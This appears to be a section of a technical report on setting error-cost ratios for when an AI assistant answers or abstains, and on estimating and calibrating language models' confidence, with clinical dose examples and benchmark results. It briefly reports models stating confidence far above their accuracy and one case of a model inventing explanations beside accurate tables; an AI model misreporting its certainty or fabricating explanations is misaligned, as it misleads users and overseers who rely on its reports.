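A researcher can construct informative decisions instead of waiting for them to occur. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a person sees the results of two diagnostic systems, such as how many cancers each finds and how many false alarms it raises, and picks one. The systems differ only in their threshold. A person with a fixed cost ratio likes the results more as the threshold rises to some point and less beyond it, so a search can close in on that point. Each round takes four comparisons and halves the remaining range.

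The number of comparisons therefore grows with log(1/ε), far more slowly than the number of passive observations, which grows with 1/ε. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrow the range to about 0.03, and ten rounds narrow it to about 0.001. But this assumes that people can tell the systems apart. If someone answers unreliably whenever the difference in value between two systems is below some threshold, more questions stop improving the guaranteed precision at a level that depends on the square root of that threshold.

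Ali and colleagues ran the first user study of this method, with the ten people mentioned above. The ratios they recovered ranged from 1.8 to 31, a wide spread for graduates aged 25 to 28 considering the same disease. The highest ratio is also the least certain, because given where the search stopped, it could be anything from about 20 to 63. In 15 further comparisons, the recovered ratios predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, but the study had no simpler method to compare this with. It also showed results as numbers out of 100 patients, a scale on which one error in a thousand is hard to see.

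A more direct method is to have people choose between a gamble and a sure thing. The researcher offers someone either no answer or an answer with a 95% chance of being right, then varies the percentage until the person has no preference. That percentage is the answer threshold, and λ can be calculated from it. But if the person wavers between 99% and 99.9%, λ could be anywhere from 99 to 999. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge a described risk differently from one they have experienced.

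Large ratios have been hard to measure in practice. Boone and colleagues offered patients and professionals a choice between a standard bowel scan and one that would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened but raise more false alarms. The median patient accepted up to 4,250 additional false alarms for that one cancer, and the median professional accepted up to 1,250. But 4,250 was the largest number on offer, and 38% of the patients still chose the scan that found the extra cancer at that number, so the patients' median is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. Answers also depended on how the choice was presented. Of the 47 participants who at first accepted any number of false alarms, 16 changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the harms.

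Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, ran a larger experiment with 1,018 British adults. Only about a quarter weighed benefits against harms. Roughly two-thirds belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it had harms and no benefits. They may value the reassurance, or they may not have believed that the screening had no benefits. Either way, we can learn as little about the ratio from their choices as from a doctor's decisions when every diagnosis is certain.

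### Comparing errors with one another

A general-purpose assistant receives questions on topics from algebra to overdoses, and researchers can't run a choice experiment for each one. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to give each of 15,000 questions its own error cost, using language models as judges. Half of the questions have answers. The other half come from AbstentionBench, and the right response to those is to decline or ask for more information.

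The method, best-worst scaling, never asks for a number. A judge sees four questions, imagines an ordinary adult relying on a wrong answer to each, and picks the one where the consequences would be worst and the one where they would be mildest. Lei and colleagues collected judgments on 18,750 such sets. Two models judged each set, and others joined in when they disagreed. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, then gave each question i a score η_i such that the odds of judging question i worse than question j are e^(η_i − η_j). Finally, they converted the scores to costs with

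L_i = 2 × e^(η_i − median η)

Lei and colleagues assign a cost of 2 to an error on the median question, where a right answer is worth 1. They chose 2 because studies of monetary choices suggest that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The resulting costs range from 0.07 to 104.7.

To check the judges, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students do the same task for 1,500 of the questions, with three students judging each set of four. The rank correlation between the students' scores and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that agreement could come from broad categories, if the students and the models both ranked medicine above trivia. Lei and colleagues therefore shuffled the models' scores within each of 38 groups of questions with similar origins, and none of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation as high as 0.71. The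 models and the students therefore agree to some extent within the groups too, although the test doesn't show how closely.

All of this evidence concerns the order of the costs. The ratios between them are less reliable, because the fitted score measures how consistently judges pick one error as worse than another, not how much worse it is. If every judge agrees that losing $20 is worse than losing $10, the fitted ratio will be enormous, although the loss is only twice as large. If judges split evenly over which of two deaths is worse, the ratio will be 1.

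Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the unit is a choice, but how far the scale is stretched is also a choice. Multiplying every difference in score by some number k before taking the exponential changes the costs a great deal but does not change the order, so the correlation with the students stays the same. The last column uses UtilityBench's penalty of 2 for declining a question that has an answer.

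| k | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Confidence needed at the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 14.5 | 81% |
| 1 (as published) | 0.07 | 104.7 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 5,485 | 99.95% |

The value assigned to the median error cost also matters. If that value and the penalty for declining an answerable question are both 2, the best policy is to answer every answerable question with a below-median error cost, however poor the guess, because a wrong answer is penalized less than declining.

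UtilityBench's costs are therefore reasonable for testing whether a model is more careful with questions that matter more, but a clinic can't use them to decide whether to demand 97% confidence or 99.95%. Researchers who study screening sometimes combine two methods. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* used a best-worst exercise to help select which features of a test to study, and a separate choice experiment to measure the trade-offs. A similar combination could fix UtilityBench's scale. If researchers measured the costs of two questions another way, such as with a gamble, they could solve for both the anchor and the stretch, and they could measure a few more questions to check whether the exponential form fits.

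### How much a wrong estimate matters

Suppose the true λ is 99 and a clinic sets it to 9. The assistant then answers when p is 0.95, for an expected loss of 4.0 per question. If the clinic sets λ to 999 instead, the assistant declines when p is 0.995 and forgoes an expected gain of 0.5. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of about ten, but the underestimate loses eight times as much in this example.

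Over many questions the gap can be wider, because a threshold that is too low also lets in more bad answers. If p is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, setting λ to 9 loses an average of 4.05 per question compared with the best policy, and setting it to 999 loses 0.04. The best policy earns only 0.05 per question here, so a clinic that sets λ too high, at 999, still loses four-fifths of the assistant's value, while setting it too low, at 9, makes the assistant harmful. These losses also depend on where p tends to lie. If every answer had a p of 0.995, the low estimate would do no harm.

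Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, argues that machine-learning researchers put too much effort into probabilities and too little into costs. In his calculations, errors in the costs did as much damage as equal errors in the probability, and often more. In some cases the expected loss reached three times its minimum. But his two kinds of mistake cost 0.3 and 0.5, and an error of 0.2 is large compared with either, so the result is weak evidence about a λ of 99.

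When stakes are high, odds are a better basis for comparison. If abstaining carries no penalty, the model should answer when its odds of being right, p/(1 − p), are greater than λ. Setting λ at half its true value therefore has the same effect as believing the odds are twice what they are. If an assistant's estimated odds are off by a factor of ten, a clinic gains little by refining λ from "between 50 and 200" to "about 100".

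### Whose costs count

The people who bear the cost of an error may not be the people who benefit from a right answer. Suppose a right dose saves a clinician time worth 1 and earns the company that runs the assistant 0.1. A wrong dose costs the clinician 10, the company 2 and the patient 98. If the company counted only its own gains and losses, it would set λ to 2/0.1 = 20 and have the assistant answer at 95% confidence. The clinician would set λ to 10, which lowers the threshold to 91%. Counting everyone, an error costs 110 and a right answer is worth 1.1, so λ is 100 and the threshold is 99%. The patient would get the same dose from the reference table, so they gain nothing from a quick answer and would prefer the assistant to stay silent.

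The combined λ is the total cost of a wrong answer divided by the total benefit of a right one. Any average of the company's 20 and the clinician's 10 would be far below 100. Liability law doesn't automatically fix the problem. If the company had to compensate the patient in full, it would lose 100 on a wrong answer but earn only 0.1 on a right one. Its λ would rise to 1,000, and it would withhold many answers worth giving.

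Adding costs across people is contestable, since it lets enough saved minutes outweigh one person's injury. People may also value the same outcomes differently. The patients in Boone and colleagues' study accepted at least 3.4 times as many false alarms per cancer as the professionals did. That is a good reason not to let professionals set the ratio alone, and Jacobs and colleagues want patients and the public to take part in later studies of their method. Because few people weigh harms at all, Dennison and colleagues instead stress the responsibility of public health bodies to appraise the evidence. For an assistant that millions of people use, a public body could likewise set a minimum λ for questions such as drug doses and leave users free to ask for more caution.

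Error costs inferred from past decisions reflect the values of whoever made those decisions. Laidlaw and Russell point out that an observer can estimate c separately for insured and uninsured patients to find out whether a doctor gives less weight to missing a heart attack in uninsured patients. If she does, an assistant trained to match her average threshold would inherit that bias.

### Deciding when the ratio is unknown

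A clinic may know only that λ lies between 10 and 1,000. If it can assign probabilities to the values in that range, it should use their average, for the reason given earlier. If it can't, it might choose the action whose worst possible regret is smaller. When p is between the two thresholds, the worst regret from answering is 1,000(1 − p) − p, which occurs if λ is 1,000, and the worst regret from abstaining is p − 10(1 − p), which occurs if λ is 10. These are equal when p/(1 − p) is 505, halfway between 10 and 1,000, so the assistant should answer only when p is above 99.8%. The odds required are 505 rather than 100, the midpoint in powers of ten, because the largest losses are at the high end of the range.

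Another approach is to limit abstentions instead of estimating the cost of errors. For systems that sort cases into two classes, Guan and colleagues propose a separate limit for each class. With only one overall limit, a system can abstain mostly on the rare class, which is often the one that matters. In one of their tests, on abalone data, an older method with an overall limit of 30% declined to classify 73% of the rare cases. Their method, with separate limits of 30%, declined to classify 28% of them.

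Limits like these are easier to agree on than costs, but they also imply costs. Lei and colleagues prove that capping the number of unnecessary refusals is equivalent to setting a fixed penalty for each one, equal to the value of being allowed one more. Suppose a clinic's pharmacist can take 50 questions a day, and the assistant refers to the pharmacist the 50 it would lose most by answering. If the least risky of those has a λ of 99 and a p of 0.95, answering it would lose 4 in expectation. The clinic is in effect setting a penalty of about 4 for each abstention. If that seems too high, the clinic has reason to raise the limit by hiring a second pharmacist.

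## How well can a model's chance of being right be estimated?

A clinic with a λ of 99 needs a confidence signal that ranks answers well and is also accurate at confidence levels around 99%. Researchers have tried about half a dozen kinds of signal on language models. Most rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but recent comparisons rarely include thresholds near 99%.

### Why text is harder than a fixed set of classes

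A character reader gives every letter in an alphabet a probability, so the probability of its best guess is already a rough estimate of p. A language model gives probabilities to tokens instead. Asked for an anesthetic limit, it might put 35% on "300 mg", 30% on "200 mg", 20% on "0.2 g" and 10% on "two hundred milligrams". The most probable wording is "300 mg", but the other three all mean 200 mg and total 60%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that a token probability mixes variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning.

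Length distorts the figure too. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a 20-token reply with 0.95 on every token has a probability of 36%. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities and convert the result back to a probability, which gives that reply 0.95. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the token that states a drug's dose has 0.3, the average is still 0.93.

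Using the lowest token probability in the reply avoids this. Yang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B's answers to mathematics problems. They scored the resulting decisions to attempt or hand over with macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives both decisions equal weight. The lowest token probability of a single answer scored 0.76, about the same as two methods that needed five answers each (0.78 and 0.75).

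A long reply can also be partly right. If it gives the correct dose but the wrong interval before the next one, no single p describes it. Even a short answer can be partly right. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and count "24.8" as correct and "25" as partially correct.

### Token probabilities and P(True)

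The average token probability takes little extra computation, since the model already computes the token probabilities, but it is a weak signal of whether an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues compared it with other signals on three small open models and three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers with each signal. Of the answers withheld for a low average token probability, 59% were wrong. For semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, the figure was 85%.

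Token probabilities are even less informative for models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens can have high probabilities even if the reasoning was poor. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues studied a signal that gets around the wording problem, called P(True). The model sees a question with a proposed answer and has to say whether the answer is true or false. Terven and colleagues compute the signal from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If z is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", then

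P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 3, for example, gives a probability of 95%. The simple correction mentioned earlier replaces z with αz + β, with α and β fitted to graded answers.

This correction made a large difference for Qwen3-14B. Terven and colleagues tested the model on trivia questions from TriviaQA at thresholds of 65% and 85% and averaged the results. With the uncorrected signal, the system answered 71.0% of the questions and got 35.7% of those wrong. With the corrected signal, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. Its average score rose from below zero to slightly above zero. The ROC AUC was 0.779 with both signals.

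### What a stated percentage measures

The easiest way to estimate a closed commercial model's chance of being right is to ask it for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 15 models with 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about facts that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

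Newer models vary just as much. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models who had written various stories, papers and comments. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated an average confidence of 43%. Claude Fable 5.2 tended to be underconfident, and only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The last two figures are shares of all answers, most of which had low confidence, so the error rate among confident answers is higher.

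Two models can also have nearly the same stated confidence but very different error rates. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and 97.1% of its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, but only 84.3% of its answers were right. With λ at 30, answering every question would have given GPT-5.6 Sol an average score of 0.1 per question and Gemini an average of −3.9.

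A model's estimates of its chance of being right are less accurate on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model put its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7% on average, but resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while a forecast of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. The model was better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chances, and tended to give higher probabilities to those it resolved.

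How a model is asked for its confidence affects the quality of the estimate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared several ways of eliciting confidence from four models on three sets of open-ended questions. The table gives the average ROC AUC for a single reply and for five replies combined.

| What the model states | One reply | Five replies |
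|---|---|---|
| A percentage, after reasoning | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two candidate answers, each with a percentage | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Several candidates and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Hedging words, converted to a number | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Naming alternatives probably helps because the model has to compare them. Suppose a model gives 80% to a limit of 200 mg and, when asked separately, 70% to a limit of 300 mg, although the two can't both be right. A method called DiNCo divides the first figure by the sum of the two, which gives 80/150, or 53%, and then averages the result with the agreement between samples. It was among the best methods that Wang and Zhang tested.

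There is also some doubt about whether a stated percentage estimates correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision much better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in ROC AUC, averaged over 46 combinations of model, questions and wording. If it measured only correctness, one might expect it to predict both about equally well, as token probabilities did.

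This gap could arise even if stated confidence were a noisy but unbiased estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict its abstentions very well, however poorly it predicts errors. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that don't reason at length, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (a median AUC of 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49, no better than chance). This argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness, which is less plausible in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

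A stated confidence of 95% is therefore still useful, and for many reasoning models it may be the best signal available. But it seems to partly measure how likely the model is to stick to its answer, so a clinic needs to check stated confidence against graded answers before applying a threshold to it.

### Semantic entropy on ten answers

If a model doesn't know something, its answer often changes when it tries again. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, turns this into a number. Suppose an assistant answers the same dose question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens:

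| Wording | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "200 mg" | 3 | 200 mg |
| "0.2 g" | 2 | 200 mg |
| "two hundred milligrams" | 1 | 200 mg |
| "300 mg" | 3 | 300 mg |
| "270 mg" | 1 | 270 mg |

A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "200 mg with adrenaline" implies "200 mg", but not the other way round, so those two would go in separate groups. Here there are three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is the sum of −s ln s over the shares s:

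−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

If each wording counted as a different answer, the entropy would be 1.50, which would make the assistant look less certain than it is. If all ten answers meant 200 mg, the semantic entropy would be 0 however they were worded. If all ten gave different doses, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30.

A developer needs graded answers to convert an entropy of 0.90 into a probability. Semantic entropy is also no longer the best way to use several samples. With five samples per question, Wang and Zhang measured an average AUC of 0.76 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT, which checks how far the other samples support the answer. Combining five stated distributions, as in the table above, gave 0.83.

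Entropy is also too coarse when penalties are severe. It is 0 for every question on which all ten samples agree, so it can't separate a p of 98% from a p of 99.9% among those questions. Nor is agreement among ten samples strong evidence of certainty, because a model that gives some other answer 5% of the time will still give the same answer ten times in 60% of cases. More samples would help, but generating a hundred answers per question takes a lot of compute.

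### Errors that every sample repeats

Checking whether a model's repeated answers to a question agree can only reveal errors that vary between samples. An invented birthday tends to vary, but if the training text is full of an outdated dose limit, the model may give that limit in every sample. Terven and colleagues note that agreement can miss such consistent errors, and that Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors.

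Even a few consistent errors matter when λ is large. Suppose an assistant would get 900 of 1,000 questions right. Of its 100 errors, 80 vary between samples and 20 are always the same. A perfect agreement filter withholds the 80 and lets through the other 920 answers, so selective risk falls from 10% to 2.2%. With λ at 99, the assistant scores 900 − 20 × 99 = −1,080. It would be worth using only if λ were below 45, and drawing more samples wouldn't change that.

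A second model can catch some of these errors. Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker model's answer added useful information. But models trained on much the same text may share the same false belief, and discussion between them doesn't reliably correct it. In one multi-agent method that Wang and Zhang tested, models in the minority could switch to the majority's wrong answer. Graded answers are more promising evidence, because they can show that a model is often wrong about a certain kind of question even when it gives the same answer every time.

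### Probes and trained selectors

A probe is a small classifier that learns from graded answers. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It needs access to the model's internals but adds almost no computation to answering a question.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, probes were about as good as semantic entropy on the original models. At the same coverage as one model trained to abstain, average selective risk was 31.5% with probes and 31.3% with semantic entropy. After further training for accuracy, the models answered better, but their own confidence signals often got worse, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted to the trained models still worked well, with an average selective risk of 26.0%, against 27.4% for semantic entropy.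 Developers should therefore expect to refit a confidence signal each time they update the model.

Kumaran's results on Gemma 4 31B give little support to the idea that the activations contain an accurate estimate of p that the model fails to report. A probe of the activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer with an AUC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Combining the model's token probabilities and stated confidence predicted correctness at least as well. A more complex classifier might extract more information from the activations.

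Terven and colleagues trained a model to judge answers. They had Qwen3-14B answer each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times, and graded the 8,000 answers by exact match with a list of accepted ones. They then trained a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights for the same model, to predict the grade from the question and answer alone. They calibrated this selector on another 500 questions. The original model wrote all the answers, and the system released an answer only if the selector's estimated probability that it was correct was above the threshold.

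On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, the selector averaged 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk over thresholds of 65% and 85%, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for calibrated P(True). The table shows the results for each threshold separately, which is more informative. Each pair of figures is coverage followed by selective risk, and answering beats silence only if the risk is below the limit in the third column.

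| Questions | Threshold | Risk limit | Calibrated P(True) | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 35% | 40.2%, 23.0% | 41%, 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 15% | 0.1%, 0% | 20.9%, 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 65% | 35% | 21.2%, 63.2% | 14.7%, 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 85% | 15% | 0.2%, 100% | 4.3%, 33.8% |

At the 65% threshold on TriviaQA, coverage is almost equal, so the drop in risk from 23.0% to 16.2% is a fair measure of better selection. Nearly all the added coverage comes from the 85% threshold, where P(True) released only two answers.

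All three training runs produced an improvement. Refitting P(True) on the same 8,000 graded answers did not, so the selector must have learned something from the questions and answers that the single P(True) score didn't contain. Training the three selectors took less than two hours on one machine. The project also trained the answering model with reinforcement learning, but the results were inconclusive.

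However, these results provide little evidence about performance at a λ of 99. The highest threshold that Terven and colleagues tried was 95%, which corresponds to a λ of 19. At that threshold, the selector answered 1.3% of the time on 200 TriviaQA questions, or about eight answers over the three runs. All of them were right, but eight answers are too few to show that the error rate is below 5%, let alone below 1%.

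### When the questions change

The lower half of the table shows results on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Terven and colleagues applied the selector to 500 of them without refitting it. It still ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUC of 0.787 against 0.648. But it released too many wrong answers at both thresholds, and its average score was −0.012, below the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining.

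Harder questions can cause this even if the signal works as before. Suppose half of a model's answers to the old questions are right, and a certain score is nine times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. An answer with that score is then 90% likely to be right. If only a fifth of the answers to the new questions are right, the odds start at 1 to 4 instead of even, and the same score raises them to 9 to 4, a 69% chance of being right. NQ-Open was much harder for Qwen3-14B than TriviaQA. When the model chose whether to answer, 74% of its NQ-Open answers were wrong, compared with 43% on TriviaQA.

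Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, with an AI model proposing labels and one person checking them, and found 40 that the automatic grader had wrongly marked as errors. They chose the 150 to cover different cases, so the sample doesn't show how common grading mistakes were overall. Correcting those labels left the TriviaQA result almost unchanged and moved the NQ-Open score to −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.006. The selector may therefore not have made results on NQ-Open worse, but there is no evidence that it improved them.

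Kamath and colleagues found in 2020 that the raw confidence of question-answering models became unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and that a calibrator did better if it had seen some examples from outside its original domain. Yang and colleagues report more encouraging transfer for models trained to decide before answering, but deciding whether to attempt a problem is much less demanding than giving a probability that has to be accurate at 99%. Formal guarantees don't remove the difficulty with unfamiliar questions. Conformal methods, for instance, assume that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration.

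A clinic that buys a selector fitted to trivia would need to recalibrate it on graded dose questions. It would also need to check the selector's calibration separately for rare drugs and frail patients, since a selector can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about a small group.

### What AA-Omniscience can and cannot show

AA-Omniscience is the best-known current comparison of how well models choose which questions to answer and which to abstain on. Jackson and colleagues at the company Artificial Analysis built it from 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They tell each model that abstaining is better than being wrong and that it should answer only if it is confident. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Abstentions and partially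 correct answers count as 0.

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and only three scored above 0. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Scores are now far higher, even though Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

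These scores use a λ of 1, so answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. A different λ can reverse the models' ranking. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, and its score of 46 means it got 22% wrong. For Carbon, Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it didn't get right. That rate and its score of 54 imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

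| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 | Silence is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | about 13 | λ ≈ 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | −152 | λ ≈ 3 |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its overall score isn't in the top three, so it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly, and its break-even λ must be below 30. At a λ of 99, all three would score lower than a model that never answered.

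These models could still be useful when errors are severe. The instructions don't include a penalty of 99, and a model might abstain more if they did. A developer could also add a selector to any of them. The questions are hard by design, so error rates on routine ones should be lower. But a high place in this ranking is weak evidence that a model is safe to ask about doses.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

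With a long reply, a system doesn't have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing. It can split the reply into separate claims, estimate p for each and drop the ones below the threshold. Suppose a reply about an anesthetic contains five claims, each worth 1 if right and −99 if wrong:

| Claim | p | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.995 | 0.5 |
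| D | 0.97 | −2.0 |
| E | 0.90 | −9.0 |

The whole reply has an expected value of −8.8, so abstaining altogether is better than sending it. Sending only the first three claims is better still, at 2.2. A single confidence score for the whole reply would not show this option.

Each claim in a reply needs its own confidence estimate. SelfCheckGPT can provide this by sampling the whole reply several times and checking how many of the other versions support each sentence. It misses errors that every version repeats.

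Dropping claims can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose an answer gives the usual dose limit for a drug, then adds that the limit should be halved for patients with liver failure. Removing only the second claim could lead to such a patient being injured. The system should either remove both claims or keep the first and add that it can't give a reliable limit for patients with liver failure.

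Grading whole answers can also conceal bad claims. Sánchez describes one case in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of figures with invented explanations, which checking only the numbers would have missed. A single case doesn't show how common this is. Sánchez also had six models answer 41 questions by searching a folder of financial documents. Even among irrelevant documents, the models were right at least 92% of the time on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of the time on those that needed five, depending on the model.

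Sánchez recommends that each claim carry a "receipt", a reference to the document that supports it. With receipts, a reader could have kept the tables and discarded the invented explanations. A receipt doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, since the document may be out of date, but a clinician can check it in seconds, which nobody can do with a stated confidence of 97%.

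## What can be guaranteed when almost no error is tolerable?

If λ is 99 and an assistant is right only 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, each of those answers loses 4 points on average. They would break even if the reported confidence were accurate.

A clinic therefore needs to know whether the assistant's error rate near the top of the scale is 1% or 5%. With λ at 999, it needs to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.5%. Distinguishing between such low rates requires many very accurately graded answers.

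### Calibration near certainty

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers have perfectly calibrated confidences below 99%, and the other 50 are marked 99% but are right 95% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, which is very low, but the clinic would use only those 50 answers, and they lose 200 points in total.

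*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes calibration error as only a loose upper bound on the loss from acting on a model's probabilities. On the scale used here, the bound is (1 + λ) times the calibration error. With λ at 99 and a calibration error of 0.002, the loss can be as high as 0.2 per question, and the loss in the example reaches that limit.

*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes judging each gap against the error rate that the stated confidence implies. A five-point gap at 55% confidence means an error rate of 50% instead of 45%, but at 95% confidence it doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%. The proposed measure adds 1/(1 − c) for every wrong answer given with confidence c, then divides the total by the number of answers. A calibrated model scores about 1, and the 50 answers above score about 5. Among 1,000 answers,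 a single wrong one at 99.999% confidence adds 100 to this measure and at most 0.001 to the expected calibration error. The measure is so sensitive that one mistake in the answer key could greatly inflate it.

Models often state confidence near the top of the scale, but they do so in coarse steps. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model stated 90% or more on over nine-tenths of the questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 older models to guess people's lifespans and say how likely each guess was to fall within a given range. Chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models in 61%. If a model states nothing between 95% and 100%, its stated confidence can't separate answers that are 99% likely to be right from those that are 99.9% likely.

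Developers can get a finer score from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible digit of its stated confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of examples with such a score and 39.7% with the stated numbers.

A model that is perfectly calibrated at 99% overall can still be underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others, a problem that *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) aims to detect. Suppose an assistant marks 1,000 answers 99%. It is right on 99.9% of the 900 about common drugs and 91% of the 100 about rare ones, or about 99% overall. With λ at 99, the 1,000 answers score about 10 in total, while the 900 about common drugs alone would have scored 810.

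### How many graded answers are enough

If a system's error rate is b, the chance that m independent answers are all right is (1 − b)^m. A clinic that finds no errors in m answers can rule out an error rate of b with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less, so m must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b), or roughly 3/b.

| Error rate to rule out | λ at which it breaks even | Answers needed, none wrong | Answers needed, one wrong |
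|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The 3,000 answers must be ones the system would release, so if its coverage is 20%, the clinic needs 15,000 graded questions. ConfidenceBench, the calibration test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 questions. A model that got all of them right could still have an error rate of 1.5%. Running the same questions three times, as they did, doesn't add new ones.

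A system's true error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of getting 299 answers right in a row, and with 0.1% it has a 74% chance.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 2% of a test's reference answers are wrong. An assistant that is always right would appear to make 20 errors in 1,000 answers and would score −1,000 with λ at 99. Without checking the key, nobody could use this test to show that an error rate is below 2%.

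A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting bad grades raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four points and that of a Claude Sonnet model by three. The automatic grader had failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell", and one answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when the model had correctly said eight.

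Grading long answers is harder still. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) checked three automatic graders by hand on 100 answers from a dataset with many long ones. Two graders that counted shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes. The third, a language model, made 4 after they had tuned it on the same 100 answers.

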